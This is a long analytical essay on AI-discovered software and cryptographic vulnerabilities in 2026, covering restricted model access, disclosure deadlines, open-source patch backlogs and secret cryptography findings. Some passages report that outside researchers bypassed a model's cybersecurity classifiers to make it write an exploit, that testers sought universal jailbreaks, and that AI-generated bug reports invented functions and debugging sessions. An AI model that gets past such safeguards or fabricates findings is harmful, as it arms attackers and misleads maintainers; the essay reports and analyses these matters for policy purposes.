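By June, Project Glasswing had about 200 members. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access. Anthropic limited access because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. When places are scarce, it makes sense to choose members whose software reaches the most people, because one repair at Microsoft protects more users than one at a small firm. But small firms write much of their own software, and no other company will search it for them.

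Independent researchers did not receive the model, although individuals with no stated employer had found about a third of member firms' published flaws before the launch. Anthropic offered security professionals a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which gave them access to its public models with some safeguards removed. Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos Preview. A large company is easier to vet than an individual and has more to lose from misuse, but Anthropic kept its best tool from many of the people most experienced at finding flaws in other companies' software.

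Foreign banks complained most loudly. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and several other US banks had access by late April. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have the model "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Michael Theurer, the German central bank's chief supervisor, argued in Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) that European banks needed it to protect themselves. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, complained that British banks also lacked access, according to IEP Bocconi's *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*.

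In April, Retail Banker International cited people who expected European banks to get access within days or weeks, subject to security checks. The banks were still waiting on 19 May. Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators that Bailey chairs, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Regulators can learn from a briefing what kind of attack to expect, but a bank cannot use it to search its own code. The difference between a briefing and access matters less in an ordinary embargo, because a description of the flaw is most of what a defender needs.

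Anthropic excluded Chinese and Russian firms. It did not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. In the launch announcement, Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

Embargoes usually include whoever can repair the flaw, a rule that would favor including Huawei and Lenovo. Intel told Lenovo about Spectre and Meltdown because Lenovo sold computers with the faulty chips. Huawei and Lenovo have customers around the world who are exposed while flaws in the companies' products stay unfixed. But telling Lenovo about one flaw gives it no power over other companies' products, while Mythos Preview would let any user search everyone's software for flaws. Anthropic can therefore defend withholding the model from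 these companies more easily than it could defend withholding reports of flaws. Members could still report flaws in Chinese products to their makers, at the risk that the Chinese government would learn of them within two days.

### Reported access by outsiders

The restrictions may have failed on the first day. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group had been using Mythos Preview since its launch. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of that report, one of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's earlier practices.

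The story relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which is better evidence than an anonymous claim. Anthropic said it was investigating reported access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread further. The group's source said its members had not used the model for cybersecurity, but outsiders could not easily check this.

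David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. His reasoning follows the same logic as CERT/CC's calculation for embargoes. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but nothing in the public reports supports that. Anthropic could cancel a leaked login once it learned of the leak, but the group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch.

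### Claude Fable 5 and the end of exclusive access

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had moved from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. As late as 2 June, in the post about new members, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed. A week later it declared them robust enough. It may have been finishing them when it wrote the post, since it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the release.

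The safeguards use separate AI systems, called classifiers, to screen for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of tasks. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

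Members of Project Glasswing received Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and it costs less than half as much as Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8. According to Mosk, US government testers measured a smaller gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, with scores of 57 and 38. On either set of figures, members still had much stronger tools than the public, and the upgrade widened their lead.

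The general release therefore gave the public the model's other abilities without ending the defenders' head start. From then on, the head start depended partly on the classifiers. The classifiers also block defenders, as Madhavapeddy found with his own web library, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whoever makes it. They could not restrict comparable models from other companies, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months.

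Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a member of Project Glasswing, who had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write a demonstration exploit for one.

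Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

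Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still negotiating access for other members, including those abroad. Anthropic had said that its other models were unaffected, so members could presumably still use Mythos Preview. Even so, the episode exposed a weakness of lending defenders a tool, because they can lose access to a model in an afternoon, whereas no government can take away a maintainer's knowledge of a flaw. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that foreign banks began to look for additional suppliers because of this risk.

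In October Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into the most specialised of three access levels in an expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which other security teams can apply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can now use Mythos 5.2, and the public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic has set no date for removing that difference in safeguards.

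## Thousands of reports at once: open-source maintainers and the fixing backlog

The large companies in Project Glasswing employ security teams, and Mosk found that they fixed flaws in their own code at about their usual speed. But open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers. By early November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their partners had sent open-source maintainers more than 7,000 reports of flaws, and the maintainers had fixed about 1,100.

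### From a model's output to a released fix

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source projects. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported after this review | 1,862 | The firms and Anthropic |
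| Reported without it | 3,225 | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

Software does much of the initial sorting. According to OpenAI, one search tool in its Patch the Planet initiative passes each candidate to AI judges that look for duplicates and false positives. But duplicates are hard to catch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell in November because many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's earlier ones. Findings can also duplicate other people's work. The security company VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

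A human reviewer then reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes the report. This is the slowest part of Anthropic's process. The firms confirm 94% of what they review, but the review is still needed because the model gets severity wrong more often than it reports bugs that don't exist. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, Anthropic reported.

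The report then goes privately to the maintainer, who has to judge it again. A guide from the PHP Foundation suggests asking who can trigger the flaw, what an attacker would gain and which versions have it. The maintainer should run any exploit only on an isolated machine, because it is untrusted code written to break software. The maintainer then writes a test that fails on the faulty code, fixes the flaw and searches the rest of the project for the same mistake. That search matters more now, because people with language models can use the advisory to look for similar flaws. On release day the maintainer merges the fix, releases the new version and publishes the advisory, ideally within hours.

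Models can already do more of this work than most projects let them. Lbath and colleagues found agents that write and check their own patches without help. On one benchmark, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85% of the time, so a maintainer would still want to read every patch. Some decisions also depend on facts outside the code, such as which users a program is supposed to trust and how many old versions it will support.

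### How the two programmes send reports

OpenAI began Patch the Planet in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits, which initially committed its whole research staff. An engineer first asks the maintainers where help would be most useful, then spends a week on their code, checks each finding by hand and writes patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. The first participants included curl, Python and the Go project.

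Maintainers quoted on the programme's website liked the results. One received working patches that needed only minor changes, and complained that other AI reports were "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Trail of Bits chose the quotations, but they are consistent with what maintainers say elsewhere about AI reports.

Writing patches remained a bottleneck even with this help. At one count, 1,376 of the 2,055 reports that Trail of Bits listed still had no patch. Engineers had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472 and 207 were still open.

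The reports are also spread very unevenly across projects. Trail of Bits' published list of findings has well over a hundred entries for Scapy, a tool for building and reading network traffic. Several describe malformed messages that stop Scapy from capturing traffic, and three of those involve short messages in the same login protocol. One repair might fix several of these entries, or each might need its own, but someone has to read them all in either case.

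Anthropic searches more widely and had scanned over 1,000 projects by May. By November it had sent reports to 680 projects. It sends unreviewed findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. Other maintainers asked it in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's free service, OSS Scanner, periodically searches the code of projects that sign up.

### What share of reports leads to a fix

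Lbath and colleagues collected results from these and other programmes:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bulk reports to outside maintainers** | | | |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm, to November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent, to June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
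| syzbot, within 90 days, 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| **Selected reports to outside maintainers** | | | |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Built into the project's own work** | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days, to 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |

Syzbot and OSS-Fuzz are older automated systems that feed programs unusual inputs until something breaks. Syzbot tests the Linux kernel, and its reports led to fixes about as often as the reviewed AI reports do now, so bulk reporting produced a low share of fixes even before language models arrived. OSS-Fuzz had the most reports of all, yet projects fixed 71% of them, so large numbers alone need not lead to a low share of fixes.

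The comparison is rough because the reports differ in age. If a programme sent reports evenly for five months and maintainers fixed every one after exactly three months, only 40% would be fixed at the end of the fifth month, because the reports from the last three months would still be open. However, age cannot explain all of Anthropic's low share. Its count on 22 May was 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, more than 900 would have remained open five months later, though some were duplicates that Anthropic has since removed.

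Selected programmes also tend to report more serious flaws, which maintainers would be embarrassed to leave open, while a bulk search turns up many that a busy maintainer can reasonably postpone. Anthropic's directly sent reports may include false positives, which maintainers won't fix. But false positives could explain the whole gap between 25% and 5% only if about four in five direct reports were invalid, which is unlikely when reviewers confirm 94% of the findings they check. Lower severity and later reporting dates probably account for much of the rest.

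Flaws seem to get fixed much faster when the people fixing them own the code. In three weeks in spring 2026, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own programs. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the customers' control over their own code. The flaws in that code may also have been easier to fix.

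### curl: from false reports to too many true ones

curl has billions of installations. In 2025 only about 5% of the security reports it received described a real vulnerability. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, dissects a typical fake, in which the faulty function did not exist and the reporter had made up the debugging session. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying bounties for reports.

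The number of reports later recovered, but most were now accurate. Ending the bounty had removed one reason to send invented flaws, and the models had also improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A developer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that does not exist, but a well-argued report of a real bug takes hours or days to assess. Many of these bugs have no security effect, and several people running the same tool often report the same bug. Once curl's developers have confirmed a flaw, they can usually fix it quickly.

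Patch the Planet was short of patches because outside engineers had already done most of the assessment. At curl, the developers assess reports themselves, so a model that only writes patches would save them little time. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, not including the cost of fixing any flaws.

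curl's decision to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public looks sensible in this light. It removes the secret handling for the reports that make up most of the load, and lets volunteers outside the security team help.

### A deadline or none

Anthropic and OpenAI have opposite policies on publication. Anthropic shortened its deadlines on 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero announced a cut to its own. The table draws on Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and the full text of its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, as well as OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

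| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | No fixed limit; usually the maintainer must agree |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | OpenAI may publish |
| If the maintainer does not reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | OpenAI may publish or tell bodies such as CISA |
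| Full details after a patch | 45 days later | 30 days later | No fixed limit |
| Large batches | Agree on a pace first | Agree on a pace first | No general rule |

Anthropic gives the same main reason as Project Zero, that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same bug. It allows 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, and longer for flaws in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to repair. Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, has a general *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that sets the 90+30 limit Project Zero used until November. Within the programme, OpenAI leaves disclosure to the maintainers.

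A 30-day deadline is reasonable for one flaw. Anthropic reported in May that high- or critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. But if one person fixes several flaws one after another at that rate, the second fix arrives on day 28, the third on day 42, and the fourth on day 56. The third meets the deadline only with the extension. A maintainer facing many deadlines at once may also start fixing flaws in order of due date instead of severity.

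Anthropic had not been enforcing even its old 90-day limit. When it announced the new one, it still held overdue, unpublished reports of high and critical flaws. It gave those maintainers another 30 days and plans to publish the reports after that. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Maintainers will learn to ignore the deadline if Anthropic keeps extending it, but enforcing it may mean publishing many serious unfixed flaws at once.

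The deadline does not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic has not said which limit those follow. On a plain reading, this exempts many of the 63% of reports that were sent directly.

OpenAI's approach avoids mass publication, but it does not force a decision. PHP's developers discussed a memory flaw for two years without agreeing on a repair, and an open-ended policy lets many such delays continue unseen. OpenAI can publish if a maintainer has not acted diligently, but that does not help when a diligent maintainer has too much to do. In November, Patch the Planet had about 1,600 reports without a fix, a list that would be valuable to a thief. Even at the older rate that Herr and colleagues measured for Chrome, outsiders would find about 150 of 1,600 flaws within three months.

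### A queue with numbers

Suppose a project receives 30 valid reports at the start of each month and fixes 10 a month, oldest first. The last two columns show how many unfixed flaws have passed each deadline.

| End of month | Reported | Fixed | Still open | Past 90 days | Past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
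| 4 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 6 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |

Under the 90-day deadline, no flaws are overdue for the first three months, even though the backlog is growing. After that, the number of overdue flaws grows by 20 a month under either deadline, because maintainers receive 20 more reports a month than they fix. The longer deadline delays this growth by three months but does not slow it.

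Anthropic's totals followed a similar pattern between 22 May and 2 November, with reports growing by about 650 a month and patches by about 100. The number of reports without a patch rose from about 1,500 to 4,500. These unpatched reports belong to hundreds of projects, so some maintainers have no queue while others have a very long one.

Fixing serious flaws first can help more than the deadline does. If only four of the 30 monthly reports are serious and the maintainer starts with those, every serious flaw has a fix within a month and only minor ones pile up. This depends on accurate severity ratings, which is another reason for human review. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when they disagree, so a maintainer can usually move a doubtful case to the longer deadline.

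Pacing reports keeps flaws from becoming overdue, since the deadline runs from when each report is sent, but it does not shorten the wait. If the finder sent this project ten reports a month instead of 30, the maintainer would meet even a 30-day deadline, but six months' worth of findings would take 18 months to deliver. By November, the outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they and Anthropic had reported after review. Some are duplicates or already known, but Anthropic confirms that many real bugs are waiting because of limited capacity. A flaw that waits six months to be reported and then 30 days to be published stays secret for seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that flaws no longer stay secret for three months.

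### When publishing does harm and when waiting does

Take a maintainer with 100 overdue flaws who can fix ten a month. If the finder publishes them all today, attackers learn of all 100. If the finder waits instead, the result depends on how fast outsiders find the flaws that are still secret:

- At 5% a month, attackers learn of about 24 before the fixes are ready. This rate lies between those that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome and Android.
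- At 30% a month, attackers learn of about 77.

Publication also lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off a feature. If such measures fully protect users from half of the flaws, publishing leaves 50 exposed, which is worse than waiting in the first case and better in the second. These figures don't include how long attackers can exploit each flaw. Including that time would favour waiting somewhat more, because publication exposes every flaw from the first day.

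Publishing might also speed up the fixes, as it does in the model by Arora, Telang and Xu. But the vendor in that model can choose to work faster, unlike a volunteer already at full capacity. Publication could still bring in outside help, as Jeremy Stanley hoped when he proposed handling AI-found flaws in public, but a list of 100 unfixed flaws also attracts attackers.

Publishing a flaw on schedule does the most harm when the maintainer is working steadily on a fix, few others can find the flaw, and users cannot protect themselves. Waiting does more harm than publishing when nobody is working on a fix or attackers already have the flaw. As of November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. Some may be fixing the flaws without replying, but if a project is abandoned, more secrecy achieves nothing. Passing unacknowledged reports to a coordinator after 15 days is sensible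 in principle, though 1,452 would be a large burden for any coordinator.

### The cost of rushed patches

Patches written quickly can be faulty. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. AI-written patches may do better in a careful setting. Engineers had to withdraw 0.53% of the fixes that OpenAI's Defense Factory system produced for its partners. But even a low failure rate causes trouble at high volume. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If each flaw had its own fix and 0.53% of the fixes failed, Microsoft would have had to withdraw about six that month, compared with about one every three months at the previous year's volume.

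That same month, several large American systems failed within six days. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists Microsoft's email on Thursday 12 November, a nationwide halt to flights on Friday, several banks and United Airlines on Monday, and Apple services and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network on Tuesday. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*) and that companies' patching was causing short-term disruption.

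The evidence that AI-found flaws were behind the week's outages is uneven. Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed outages on rushed fixes for such flaws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some of the failures to patches that went wrong. But in Kuo's account, the operators' explanations included a network upgrade, a router and a software release, any of which can fail without a security fix being involved. Large systems also broke down before AI was finding flaws. Rushed patches are a plausible cause of some of the outages, and the evidence is strongest for the banks and the NSA, but they are a poor explanation for the whole week.

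Operators face a version of the maintainers' problem. Installing a patch at once may break a system that people depend on, but testing it for weeks widens the patch gap. Anthropic's new policy leaves operators less time to test, because the company will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45.

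## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI: secrets without a quick patch

From 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious software flaw, but removing a weak encryption method from use can take more than ten years. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies kept the details secret and set no date for publishing them.

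### How a weak method differs from a faulty program

Banks, websites and messaging services rely on a small number of published mathematical methods. Two of the most common, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, let computers with no previous contact agree on a secret key or check a digital signature. Many cryptographic flaws are coding mistakes. If one library does a calculation wrongly, its maintainer can correct it, and programs that use other libraries are unaffected. A weakness in the method itself affects every program that uses the method, including correctly written ones.

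The sender and the receiver must both support a new cryptographic method before they can use it, so operators keep the old method running for customers who do not yet support the new one. Some chips in cards and industrial equipment cannot be updated at all.

Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them years later. According to *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026), the agency warned in December that adversaries already do this. Switching to a new encryption method doesn't protect messages that attackers have already copied. Signatures are easier to fix, because a forged one is worthless once everybody stops accepting the old method.

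The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the timing as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption method, and *z* the years until attackers can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, attackers will be able to read some data too early. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the hospital needs five years to switch, and attackers can break the old method in year eight. They can then read a record sent today two years too early, and one sent just before the switch seven years too early. An embargo can help only by making *z* larger, which it does by keeping the attack from people who would not have found it themselves.

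### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards, 2017

In early 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues found that chips made by Infineon generated weak RSA keys. Anyone with the public half of such a key could calculate the private half. The researchers estimated that this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing for a 2,048-bit key, a common length. The flaw, known as ROCA, was a coding mistake rather than a weakness in RSA itself. But correcting the code did not repair the weak keys already in identity cards, laptops and security tokens around the world.

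The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February and agreed to stay silent for eight months, almost three times Project Zero's usual limit. They announced the flaw on 16 October and presented the full method about two weeks later.

Estonians use their identity cards to bank, sign contracts and vote online. In a country of 1.3 million people, about 750,000 cards had weak keys. The Estonian authorities learned of the problem at the end of August, nearly seven months after Infineon did, and told the public within a week. They closed the online directory of public keys, which an attacker would have needed to target a particular person. Engineers then moved the cards to elliptic-curve keys, which the chips already supported, and let people update their cards from home. On the night of 3 November, the government suspended the certificates of cards that still had weak keys.

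The private notice gave Estonia time to build a replacement before the attack became public, though most cardholders had not installed it by then. Estonia was also lucky that its chips supported a second cryptographic method, and it could switch off every weak card at once because it had issued them all. The notice could not protect documents already encrypted with the old keys. Anyone with a copy who could pay for the computing could still read them. No misuse of the Estonian cards is known, but decrypting an old file would leave no trace on the card.

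No single body can suspend RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography across the internet.

### Weaknesses that could be published

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a cut-down version of the standard cipher AES (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither finding affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish without endangering anyone.

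Google DeepMind's November results concerned 1,024-bit RSA keys, which some people still used. Its AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with these keys and to recover the keys themselves using fewer resources than before. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The US standards agency NIST had stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys after 2013. Operators had therefore had almost thirteen years to switch, and a further embargo would have protected only those who still had not.

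On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, the basis of several "post-quantum" standards, which are new methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than earlier attacks on the same standards. The panel advised everyone to continue moving to the post-quantum standards.

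This was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, with a short private review followed by full publication, but even two weeks of silence caused trouble. The panel's website listed a "forthcoming" statement, and people online guessed that an AI company had broken RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced it was examining such claims.

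### The findings that stayed secret

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, *Feds* reported (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

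Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies did not name any affected method or disclose their techniques or the exact dates of discovery. VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

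*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about the undisclosed details. Filippo Valsorda looked at which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove and inferred that the hidden discovery might concern widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he considered reliable. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The government and the companies have confirmed none of this, but Valsorda's reasoning shows a problem that Linux developers know well. When advice is specific enough to act on, outsiders can also learn from it where to look for the weakness.

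Vague advice also caused harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged and a US official assured reporters that "The world is not ending". Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed migration that takes down important systems.

### Pause, restrict or continue

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Reuters then reported that the agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work, reduce commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses, and give the NSA a "first look"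 at significant findings (summarised in Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

It is less clear whether the companies stopped. They mentioned no pause in their joint statement. But *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had almost halted its work in November. OpenAI had reportedly paused too. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

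Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, had set out a different position on 4 December. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports holding back a discovery while people assess it and prepare defences, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's freedom and reputation.

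| | Research | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA, as reported | Pause, then continue in a small team working with the agency | The agency sees them first |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in public | Test models before release; no pause announced | Tell the government, restrict access and withhold the methods |
| Goldwasser | Continue at full speed | Disclose carefully when systems in use are at risk |

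The best argument for a pause is that it prevents discoveries that could be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work, and a stolen attack would stay useful for as long as the old methods remained in use. A pause also avoids adding to the secrets an embargo would have to protect, since each improvement to an attack is another secret that people must keep for years.

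But the same research tests the replacements. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was choosing new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). If researchers stop now, they may discover a weakness in the new standards only after everyone has adopted them. The panel that reviewed the lattice results wants AI companies to share even their failed attacks and how much effort they put into them, because a method that resists a serious attempt deserves more trust.

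A narrower pause would make more sense. The companies could stop improving attacks on methods that operators already have instructions to replace, while continuing to test the replacements. The two kinds of work can't be fully separated, since an idea from one sometimes works in the other. The pause also wouldn't stop researchers elsewhere. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts insist that controls on research would themselves hurt national security.

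### What end date is possible?

For software, an embargo usually ends when the patch is ready. In this case the replacement already exists, because NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. What remains is a patch gap that officials measure in years:

| Authority | Official date |
|---|---|
| NSA | New equipment for national security systems must support the new methods from 1 January 2027 |
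| NIST, 2024 draft | Discourage 2,048-bit RSA and comparable methods after 2030; forbid all RSA and elliptic-curve methods in its standards after 2035 |
| European Union, 2025 roadmap | Move high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 | Plan by 2028, move the most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035 |

These dates are likely to change. According to Soghoian, NIST (2026) promised a faster timetable on 3 December. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, but they are rich software companies that control most of what they run. Other migrations have been slow. Researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, a method for fingerprinting files, in 2005, and NIST plans to retire it by the end of 2030.

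A secret is unlikely to last that long. If mathematical weaknesses were rediscovered at the same rate as Chrome bugs, 9.5% a quarter, one would have about a 20% chance of staying secret until the end of 2030 and a 3% chance until the end of 2035. Browser bugs are a poor guide because fewer people can do the mathematics, but AI is quickly increasing the number of capable searchers. At least three companies told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in this area.

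Publishing the attack can do harm even after every operator has migrated, because messages recorded earlier stay sensitive. If the last operator switches in 2035 and its data must remain private for ten years, publication in 2044 could still expose some of that data. No date protects everyone, so whoever sets one has to decide when the remaining benefit of secrecy no longer justifies its drawbacks.

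Releasing the information in stages would help. The government could name the affected methods now, so that operators know what to replace first. This would give attackers only a modest hint, since mathematicians have been attacking the main methods for decades. The government has already revealed the more valuable clue, which is that new weaknesses exist. The attack techniques could stay secret longer, with a public review every six months. The reviewers would publish them sooner if somebody else found the attack or if operators stopped making progress because they doubted the danger.

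### When a recipient may want to use the secret

OpenAI and its partners also told the US government about the PHP flaws before publication, but a spy agency could have used those for only a few weeks. Such an agency could use a weakness in a common encryption method for years, including on messages it had already collected. The NSA therefore has a reason other than protecting the public to want slow disclosure. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

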